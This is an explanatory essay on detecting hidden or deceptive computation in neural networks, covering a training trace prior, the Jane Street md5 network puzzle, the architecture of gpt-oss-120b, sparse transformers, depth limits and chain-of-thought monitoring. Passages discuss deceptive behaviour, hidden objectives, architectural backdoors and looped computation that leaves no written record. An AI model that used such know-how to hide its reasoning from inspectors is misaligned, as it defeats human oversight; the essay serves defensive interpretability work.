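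He works out the idea for Boolean circuits. A trace is a record of what each gate outputs on each training example, and a prior is a preference among models that does not depend on how well they fit the data. A training trace prior prefers circuits whose gates each output both true and false across the training examples to circuits with gates that always output the same value. In practice, it would act as a penalty during training.

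For example, in the XOR circuit of four NAND gates, the first gate, g₁, combines x₁ and x₂. Then g₂ combines x₁ with g₁, g₃ combines x₂ with g₁, and the output y combines g₂ with g₃.

Suppose the training data include every pair of inputs except true and true. Let p be the share of training examples on which a gate outputs true. Jermyn's first version of the prior rewards the gate's entropy,

−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

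which is highest, at 0.69, when the gate is true half the time, and 0 when its output never changes. His second version gives each gate the penalty

pᵐ + (1 − p)ᵐ.

If m is large, this is 1 for a gate that never changes and close to 0 for any gate that changes fairly often.

| Gate | false, false | false, true | true, false | Entropy | Penalty at m = 20 | true, true (not in training) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
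| g₁ | true | true | true | 0 | 1 | false |
| g₂ | true | true | false | 0.64 | 0.0003 | true |
| g₃ | true | false | true | 0.64 | 0.0003 | true |
| y | false | true | true | 0.64 | 0.0003 | false |

Both versions single out g₁, whose output first changes when both inputs are true. If the developers wanted OR, the circuit gives the wrong answer for that new pair, despite being right on every training example. Jermyn would rather replace a part whose output is the same on every training example with a constant. With g₁ fixed at true, g₂ becomes NOT x₁, g₃ becomes NOT x₂, and the circuit computes OR for all four pairs.

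But if the developers wanted XOR, the original circuit was correct and the repair breaks it. The training data and the traces fit both functions equally well. The prior penalizes any part that training has not tested, so it is reasonable only if an untested part is more likely to do harm than good.

g₁ stands out in the traces, but it would not stand out in a list of equal weights. If the gates use the step function, their outputs are the same at every nonzero shared weight, so g₁ would also stand out in the traces of a weight-agnostic version of the circuit. Neither Jermyn's post nor the discussion below it mentions weight-agnostic networks or NAND gates.

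### Rare events and the choice of penalty

Jermyn introduced the second version because the first penalizes too much. Suppose a classifier has one part for cats and another for dogs, and the training images include many more cats. The dog part is rarely active, so its gates have low entropy even though nothing is wrong with them. Penalizing low entropy strongly could even make a model's calculations more obscure. The second version therefore requires only that each gate produce each output at least q times in N training examples. A larger q means more evidence is needed to trust a gate, and a larger N lets rarer events count as tested.

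The post suggests setting m to about log(N/q), which looks like a mistake. With 1,000 examples and q = 10, m would be about 5, and a gate that was true on exactly ten examples would still receive 95% of the full penalty. To reduce the penalty to 5% of its full value, m has to be about 300, or three times N/q.

For neural networks, Jermyn suggests strengthening all of a unit's outgoing connections the first q times the unit is active and the first q times it is inactive. Activity early in training probably shouldn't count, so he would look only at recent examples. He compares the approach to fuzzing, in which software testers automatically run a program on many inputs to explore what it can do.

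He doubts that the versions he describes would help much on their own, because he thinks a model could defeat such measures with little extra complexity.

One commenter in the thread raised a different problem, using the example of a model that has learned addition only from sums of two single digits in ascending order, such as 3 + 7. Given 10 + 2, it answers 12. Two-digit numbers and descending order are both new to the model, yet it may be using exactly the algorithm it used in training, with no part of it active for the first time. The commenter concluded that deceptive behaviour could likewise come from well-used parts of a model, given the right input. Jermyn partly agreed, but replied that deception still requires some kind of hidden behaviour, suitably defined. On that view, a gate that has never switched is only one possible sign of hidden behaviour.

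Another commenter proposed weight decay, a technique that shrinks every weight slightly at each step of training. Weights that improve performance recover, and the rest fade towards zero. Jermyn liked the idea but thought it left the main problem unsolved. Weight decay also wouldn't help in a network with a shared weight, where no connection can fade by itself. The closest equivalent in Gaier and Ha's search is its preference for networks with few connections, which makes it harder for a useless part to spread. But the search never removes connections, so a useless part that enters a successful line of networks stays there.

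### Activity in an untrained network

A neural network's units respond to their inputs before the network has learned anything. The commenter who made this point imagined feeding photographs of dogs to a network with random weights. It might give a 1% probability of a dog for one picture, 25.78% for the next and 99.76% for another. Every unit inside it would also respond differently to different pictures, but none of this variation would be meaningful.

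The commenter argued that a penalty on activity would interfere with learning. If the photographs are all of dogs, the network should very easily learn to answer "dog" every time. But a rule that every unit must be active half the time would conflict with nearly every adjustment towards that answer, long before deception could be an issue. Jermyn replied that this was why he no longer favoured the 50% version. He also accepted that the step from circuits to neural networks is far from simple. Someone choosing among circuits can directly pick one that always outputs "dog", while a network in training has to get there by small changes.

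The same observation means that varying activity does not show that a unit is useful. An untrained layer can even get a perfect entropy score on suitable data. A unit with weights wᵢ and no bias receives the sum w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, which changes sign if every input does. If the data contain the opposite of each example, and no sum is exactly zero, every such unit is positive on exactly half of the examples, whatever its weights. Photographs don't come in opposite pairs, so the share of positive examples would vary from unit to unit, as the commenter expected.

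Useless activity can also become useful without changing. In the random layer from which a readout recovers AND, all three units vary with the inputs before anyone trains the readout. Whether that activity helps compute AND or is just noise depends on the readout. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) reports the same on a larger scale. Zhong and Andreas trained only the first and last layers, and the random layers in between supported arithmetic, recall and even text that was grammatical, though mostly nonsensical.

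Sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into many separate features that people or other models then try to label, have a related problem. They also produce features with plausible labels for transformers with random weights. In a forum discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, a commenter accepts this finding but attributes part of it to the automated labelling. The commenter is not surprised that the tools pick up features of the data rather than of the model. A random layer does not erase the difference between, say, French and English text, so some feature of its activity will track that difference even though the network has learned neither language.

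Jermyn's milder rule, which only counts how often each gate has switched, avoids most of the conflict with learning. But the commenter pointed out that gradients can't easily optimize a count, and suggested evolution instead. Jermyn thought evolution would be "much cleaner" than his own plan of adjusting weights by hand-made rules. Gaier and Ha's search could include such a count fairly easily, since it already ranks networks by more than one criterion and never uses gradients. The thread doesn't report anyone trying this.

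### The Jane Street puzzle

Even with every weight and activation available, understanding a network can take a long time. The trading firm Jane Street published a network as a puzzle and asked readers to find out what it did. According to Jane Street's *Can you reverse engineer our neural network*, the designers weren't sure that anyone could solve it. The network takes a short text and outputs 0 for almost everything, including the firm's example, "vegetable dog". The designers also made sure that solvers couldn't use gradients to work back from the output to the right input. *Reverse Engineering Jane Street's Neural Network* (2026), an independent write-up, counts 2,721 layers of weights and 55 inputs.

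The firm's account follows a university student called Alex. His first clue was that all the weights were whole numbers. Training almost never produces such values, so someone must have designed the network by hand.

The puzzle's text advised starting with the last two layers, and they turned out to be readable. The second-to-last layer compares 16 numbers, each one byte long, with 16 stored values. For each pair it uses three ReLU units and combines them as

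ReLU(v − x − 1) − 2 · ReLU(v − x) + ReLU(v − x + 1),

where v is the number that arrives and x is the stored value.

| v | ReLU(v − x − 1) | ReLU(v − x) | ReLU(v − x + 1) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x − 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x + 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| x + 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

The result is 1 only when the two are equal. The last unit adds the 16 results and has a bias of −15, so its output is positive only if all 16 match. The question was how to make the rest of the network produce those 16 bytes.

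Alex first tried to have a computer solve for the input. He turned the network into a large system of equations, with an extra whole-number variable for each ReLU to record whether its sum was negative, but the solver ran without finishing. He then simplified the network:

- In about 1,500 of the layers, 80% of the units only passed a value along, so he merged them with their neighbours.
- Where all the weights into a unit were positive, the ReLU never cut anything off, so he could bypass the unit.
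- Where two units in a layer had identical inputs, he combined them.

These steps and a few like them reduced the system from about 2 million units to 75,000, but the solver still didn't finish. Next he worked out the largest value each unit could reach, found that many could only be 0 or 1, and switched to a solver for logical formulas. After a day, the new solver had cut 200,000 true-or-false variables to 20,000, but it made no further progress.

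Alex got further when he reasoned that the designers must have wanted a puzzle that brute computation could not crack. That suggested a function that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse. The standard example is a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of scrambled bytes. The layer sizes also followed a 48-layer pattern that repeated 32 times, and when Alex asked ChatGPT which common hash functions work in 32 blocks, it answered that nearly all of them do. He fed texts into the network, computed several hashes of the same texts with ordinary programs, and compared the hashes with the numbers reaching the second-to-last layer. The numbers matched md5, an old and widely used hash function.

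He had therefore learned from the values of individual weights that the network was hand-made and which hash it was checking for. But he identified the function from the architecture's repeating pattern, the activity of one layer, and a good deal of outside knowledge.

Alex then noticed that the network gave the wrong hash for texts longer than 32 characters. He spent two days matching its units to the variables of md5 and traced the error to the first seven layers, which store the length of the text in bits. A length of 384 should be split over bytes as 128, 1, 0, 0, since 384 is 128 + 256, but the network stored it as 384, 0, 0, 0. He hoped to use the fault to run the hash backwards but couldn't. When he wrote to Jane Street, he learned that the bug was an accident.

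The intended solution was simpler. The stored bytes were the md5 hash of two lower-case English words separated by a space, like "vegetable dog". Alex had already tried all 100 million pairs from a list of the 10,000 most common words without success, but a longer list gave him the answer. He succeeded because the designers had deliberately chosen a text that people could guess, not because knowing the algorithm let him reverse the hash.

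A training trace prior might have shown that this network's final unit responds to some special input, but not which one. For a typical text, each of the 16 comparisons has about a 1 in 256 chance of a match, so on 10,000 texts each would match about 39 times. All 16 match by chance only about once in 2¹²⁸ texts, so the final unit would never have switched, and the measure would flag it.

Trained networks lack the clue of whole-number weights, but people have solved puzzles about them too. *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability challenges* describes two puzzles set by Stephen Casper, in which solvers had to work out how a trained network operated and what rule had labelled its training data. They found both answers, and tested their explanation by intervening in the network as well as inspecting it. Jermyn later took part in a 2025 study, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*,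 that did something similar with a language model. The researchers trained the model to have a hidden objective, then asked teams to investigate it without telling them what the objective was. Because the objective came from training, the training data contained evidence of it.

In all these cases, someone already knew there was something to find and could confirm the answer. Someone inspecting an ordinary model has no such help and would not know whether an unexplained part was a hidden function or a leftover of training. Even a network's designers may not know everything it does. Jane Street's staff chose every weight in their network, but they learned from Alex what it did with long texts.

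## How much computation today's models could carry in their structure

Jane Street's staff fit a hash function into their network by laying out all 2,721 of its layers for that purpose. Engineers building a large language model instead design one block, usually by adapting a published one, and stack copies of it. The architecture therefore has a short description, so it can hold little information about any particular task.

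### The code of an open model and the bits in its weights

The model gpt-oss-120b can be used to estimate how much computation a current model's structure could carry. OpenAI released its weights in August 2025, along with those of a smaller version. Raschka's *From GPT-2 to gpt-oss* describes the two as the company's first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. *GPT-OSS*, a set of annotated teaching slides hosted by Oakland University, includes nearly all of the larger model's code.

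Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 201,088. The model turns each token into 2,880 numbers, passes them through 36 blocks, and then scores every token in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next one. Each block first uses attention to move information between positions. For each token, a router then picks four of the block's 128 small networks, called experts, which process that token's position separately from the others. The blocks all have the same layout, except that in every other block attention reaches back only 128 tokens.

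The code runs to about 26,000 characters, including comments, or 208,000 bits at 8 bits per character. The dimensions in the same code imply 116.8 billion weights, nearly all of them in the experts. At 4 bits each, roughly the size at which OpenAI stored most of them, the weights take about 467 billion bits, more than two million times as many as the code.

Calls to large libraries can make code look shorter than it is, but the libraries mostly provide speed. In *microgpt*, a blog post from February 2026, Karpathy builds and trains a small relative of GPT-2 in 200 lines of Python without any libraries. About 45 of those lines, or roughly 16,000 bits, define the model, which invents plausible first names. Its 4,192 weights take about 17,000 bits at 4 bits each, so the architecture and the weights are about equally long. Making the model larger only requires changing a few settings, such as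 the number of layers, so the code barely grows while the number of weights can rise into the billions.

However, 208,000 bits, though comparatively small, is enough to specify several useful networks. The architecture of Gaier and Ha's digit network takes perhaps 7,000 to 21,000 bits, so the code of gpt-oss-120b is long enough to specify at least nine of them. The count alone doesn't rule out that a few thousand of those bits do something specific. But the code is short enough for a person to read in an afternoon, unlike the weights.

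### A standard transformer with a shared weight

If every weight in gpt-oss-120b had the same value, every token would turn into the same 2,880 numbers, so the model could not distinguish one word from another. It would also give all 201,088 tokens in its vocabulary the same score, making each equally likely to come next, whatever the prompt.

If each weight is drawn at random separately, the model does respond to its input. But the code treats all tokens alike, so each one is equally likely to get the highest score. Averaged over many draws, the model would pick the right next token once in 201,088 attempts. Any information the model has about particular words must therefore be in the weights.

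gpt-oss-120b is very far from a weight-agnostic network, but its architecture can still help in ways that don't depend on the vocabulary. Half of its blocks are biased towards recent text, and random transformer layers can support arithmetic if the layers around them are trained.

### Where the bound stops

The bound applies to the architecture specified in the code. Training can change the wiring further by driving weights to zero, but the code doesn't specify which connections this removes.

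Such wiring could hold a great deal of information. If training left only one in every 1,000 weights of gpt-oss-120b nonzero, specifying which ones would take about 11.4 bits per nonzero weight.

| Part of the description | Bits |
|---|---|
| Code | 208,000 |
| All weights, at 4 bits each | 467 billion |
| Positions of the surviving weights, if 1 in 1,000 survived | 1.3 billion |
| Values of those weights, at 4 bits each | 0.47 billion |

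In that case the positions would take nearly three times as many bits as the values, and over 6,000 times as many as the code. Neither the code nor a histogram of the nonzero weights would show any of this wiring.

A short description also doesn't limit how complicated a computation can be. Rule 110, a procedure that repeatedly updates a row of black and white cells, can be specified in eight bits, yet with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation that a computer can. The hash function md5, which gave Jane Street's solver trouble, fits into a page or two of code. But a short program cannot contain a large number of arbitrary facts, such as the capital of every country or a long list of people to treat differently. The bound is therefore good evidence that the architecture doesn't hold a large store of task-specific information. It is poor evidence against a small, general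 mechanism, which someone would have to check for by reading the code.

Developers also don't publish the code of their leading closed models. Those models may well have equally short descriptions, but outsiders can't check.

### Transformers trained to have few connections

OpenAI has trained models to have mostly zero weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) started from a design close to GPT-2 and trained it on Python code. After every training step, they kept the largest entries in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They let all the weights be nonzero at first, then gradually reduced the number allowed, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

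They then tested the models on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to match the one that opened a piece of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network, or circuit, that could still do it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

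The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections:

1. The model marks single and double opening quotes in two separate channels.
2. One unit reads these channels and responds to either kind of quote. Another gives a positive output for a double quote and a negative one for a single quote.
3. At the end of the text, attention uses the first unit's output to find the opening quote, and copies the second unit's output from there.
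4. The sign of the copied number determines which closing quote the model predicts.

For example, suppose the text has ten tokens and the opening quote gets an attention score of 5, while the other nine get 0. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so the quote gets e⁵/(e⁵ + 9), or 94% of the attention. If the second unit's output is +1 or −1 at the quote and 0 elsewhere, the copied number is +0.94 or −0.94.

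This circuit is easy to read, but its wiring alone does not determine what it does. The two units in step 2 appear to take input from the same two channels, so they must differ in their weights, presumably in a sign. If all connections had the same weight, both units would respond identically and the model could not distinguish the quotes.

A readable circuit can also reveal a fault. Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the text so far and compares the average with a threshold. Suppose one opening bracket in ten tokens gives 0.1, two give 0.2, and the threshold is 0.15. If a nested list with two opening brackets grows to 20 tokens, its average falls to 0.1, and the circuit closes it with one bracket, as if it were a flat list. Gao and colleagues predicted this kind of mistake from the circuit, then found it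 in the full sparse model and in ordinary models of similar ability. This suggests the ordinary models count brackets in a similar way.

Each of the three circuits they studied by hand took a researcher about a day to understand. The bracket circuit was harder to isolate than its small size suggests, because 283 connections link its main parts to the rest of the network. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines single weights and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models have an understandable role, far more than in an ordinary model.

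Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, both to train and to run, as ordinary models of similar ability. Part of the reason is that zeros scattered among the weights break up the full blocks of numbers that chips multiply fastest. According to Gao and colleagues, Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second when it multiplies full blocks, but only about 60 trillion per second for everything else. For a model of a given size, more zeros also mean worse predictions. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights predicts better and is easier to read, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the efficiency of ordinary ones. OpenAI adds in a 2025 post about the same work, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, that large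 parts of even these small models remain unexplained.

Gao and colleagues tried to use sparse models to study ordinary ones by training one of each together, with "bridges" that translate the activity of one into that of the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other type. The effect was weaker in a second test. These results are preliminary and come from models with four layers.

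### What a fixed number of layers rules out

A transformer's architecture limits what the model could do, whatever its weights, although we can infer little from it about what the model does. In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers whose numbers have a precision proportional to log n bits, where n is the length of the input, can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰.

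A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of some fixed depth can solve it for inputs of every length. The circuits may use AND, OR and NOT gates, and gates that, like McCulloch and Pitts's units, fire when enough of their inputs are active. A longer input may require more gates, up to a fixed power of its length, but not more layers. Transformers fit this description because a longer text gives them more positions to process in parallel but no more layers to pass through. A few layers of gates can do the arithmetic in each transformer layer, so the total depth stays fixed. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the result to much higher precision than any real model uses.

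This probably excludes the shell game, in which someone shuffles five cups n times and the task is to say where each cup ends up. Following the shuffles one by one takes n steps. Merging neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, and so on, is faster, but the number of rounds still grows with log n. Most experts believe that no circuit of fixed depth can do the task for every n, though nobody has proved it.

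This limit restricts real models less than it seems to, because it describes what happens as inputs grow without end. If each of 36 blocks could do one round of merging, a model could follow 2³⁶ shuffles, or about 69 billion. A very wide network can also use width in place of depth on inputs of limited length. Limited depth still makes some hidden computations less plausible. Jane Street's design for md5, for instance, would not fit into one pass through 36 blocks. A shallower design might exist, but it could need far more units.

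Merrill and Sabharwal see the limit as a consequence of the parallelism that makes transformers fast. That parallelism lets developers train transformers at a huge scale, and any other design with the same advantage would probably face similar limits.

### How written steps loosen the limit

A language model can get around the limit by writing out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. Each token it writes becomes part of its next input, so the text acts as a memory. The model also runs through all its layers again for each new token.

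A model can evaluate the XOR circuit made of four NAND gates by writing out each gate's output in turn. If x₁ is true and x₂ is false, it can write g₁ (true), then g₂ (false), g₃ (true) and finally y (true). Each step only requires looking up two earlier values and computing one NAND, however deep the circuit is. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves more generally that, with T intermediate steps, a transformer of fixed depth can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can.

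The power that the steps add depends on how their number grows with n. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), also by Merrill and Sabharwal, works out several cases. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) and *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) summarize these and later results. The proofs use slightly different idealized transformers, so the rows are not perfectly comparable.

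| Intermediate steps | What transformers can compute |
|---|---|
| None | only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | only problems that need very little memory (proportional to log n) |
| Proportional to n | among others, the shell game |
| Up to a fixed power of n | exactly the problems a computer can solve in that kind of time |
| Unlimited | anything a computer can |

This matters for hidden computation because a long chain of dependent steps probably has to pass through the written text, where an inspector can see it. But the theorems don't require the text to be in plain language, or to mean what it appears to mean. OpenAI's post on sparse circuits says chains of thought are currently useful for monitoring, but warns that relying on them fully would be "a brittle strategy."

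Developers can also add steps without making the model write more text. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses transformers that run the same layers repeatedly before they write anything. It cites a proof that these looped models can do every deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of rounds. A loop takes only a line or two of code, so it hardly changes the description length. It is worth looking for when reading an architecture because it removes the limit on depth and leaves no written record.

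### Architectures designed by AI systems

People have been able to read standard architectures so far partly because people designed them, but automated systems are starting to design them too. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, describe a system that proposes architectures, tests them and uses the results to propose more. It ran 1,773 experiments on linear attention, which takes less computation than standard attention, and they report that 105 of the resulting designs were state of the art. Cheng, Clark and Richardson (2025), in *Language Modeling by Language Models*, used several language-model agents to propose, criticize and program new designs. The agents produced 1,162 designs, and the system fully tested 1,062 of them by training models of 14 to 350 million weights. The best ones beat GPT-2, Mamba2 and other known designs on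 six of nine common benchmarks.

These results are about performance. It seems to be an open question whether such architectures are harder to interpret, and there are reasons to expect either answer.

The designs are still programs, usually variations on published ones. If a program is as short as gpt-oss-120b's, the same bound applies no matter who wrote it. The experiments themselves add little information, since picking the best of 1,773 unrelated candidates contributes less than 11 bits. The language model that writes the candidates can add much more, as can building each round on the last, so only the length of the final code gives a reliable limit.

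People used to decide which parts a search could use. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a language model designs both the starting architecture and the set of variations that a conventional search then explores. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026), which builds on a prototype by Karpathy, has no fixed set of parts. An agent edits the training program, runs it for five minutes, and keeps the change if the model predicts text better. This loop doesn't reward simplicity, whereas Gaier and Ha's ranking favoured networks with few connections. Many small, unexplained improvements could add up to code that works well but that nobody fully understands. A penalty for code length would be an easy precaution. The number of designs is also a problem, because few people will carefully read a thousand programs.

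### Checks on the structure

An inspector should begin by reading the computation graph, the full list of operations the model performs on its input. This is manageable for a standard transformer because its blocks repeat. Loops, extra branches, and operations that treat particular tokens differently need an explanation. Retraining can't replace this reading, because unwanted behaviour built into an architecture can survive retraining from scratch, according to the survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025).

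The inspector should then compare the graph with the published specification. For gpt-oss-120b, the graph should show 36 blocks that differ only in how far back attention reaches. The comparison is harder for the versions that companies run, because engineers merge and reorder operations to save time. Running the published and deployed versions with the same weights on the same inputs can reveal differences, but only for the inputs tried, so someone still has to explain each change.

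Finally, the inspector can replace the weights with new random ones and test the model again. This takes little compute because it involves no training. A standard transformer should do no better than guessing, on average over several draws. If the model still does a task well, the ability must come from the architecture.

The test should include shared weights as well as independent ones. Gaier and Ha's pole network does far better with a shared weight than with separate random ones, so independent draws alone could easily have missed what its architecture can do. With a shared weight, gpt-oss-120b should give every token the same score, so any departure would be easy to spot. But the test would miss a part that responds only to rare inputs unless it included one of those inputs, so it can't replace reading the graph.
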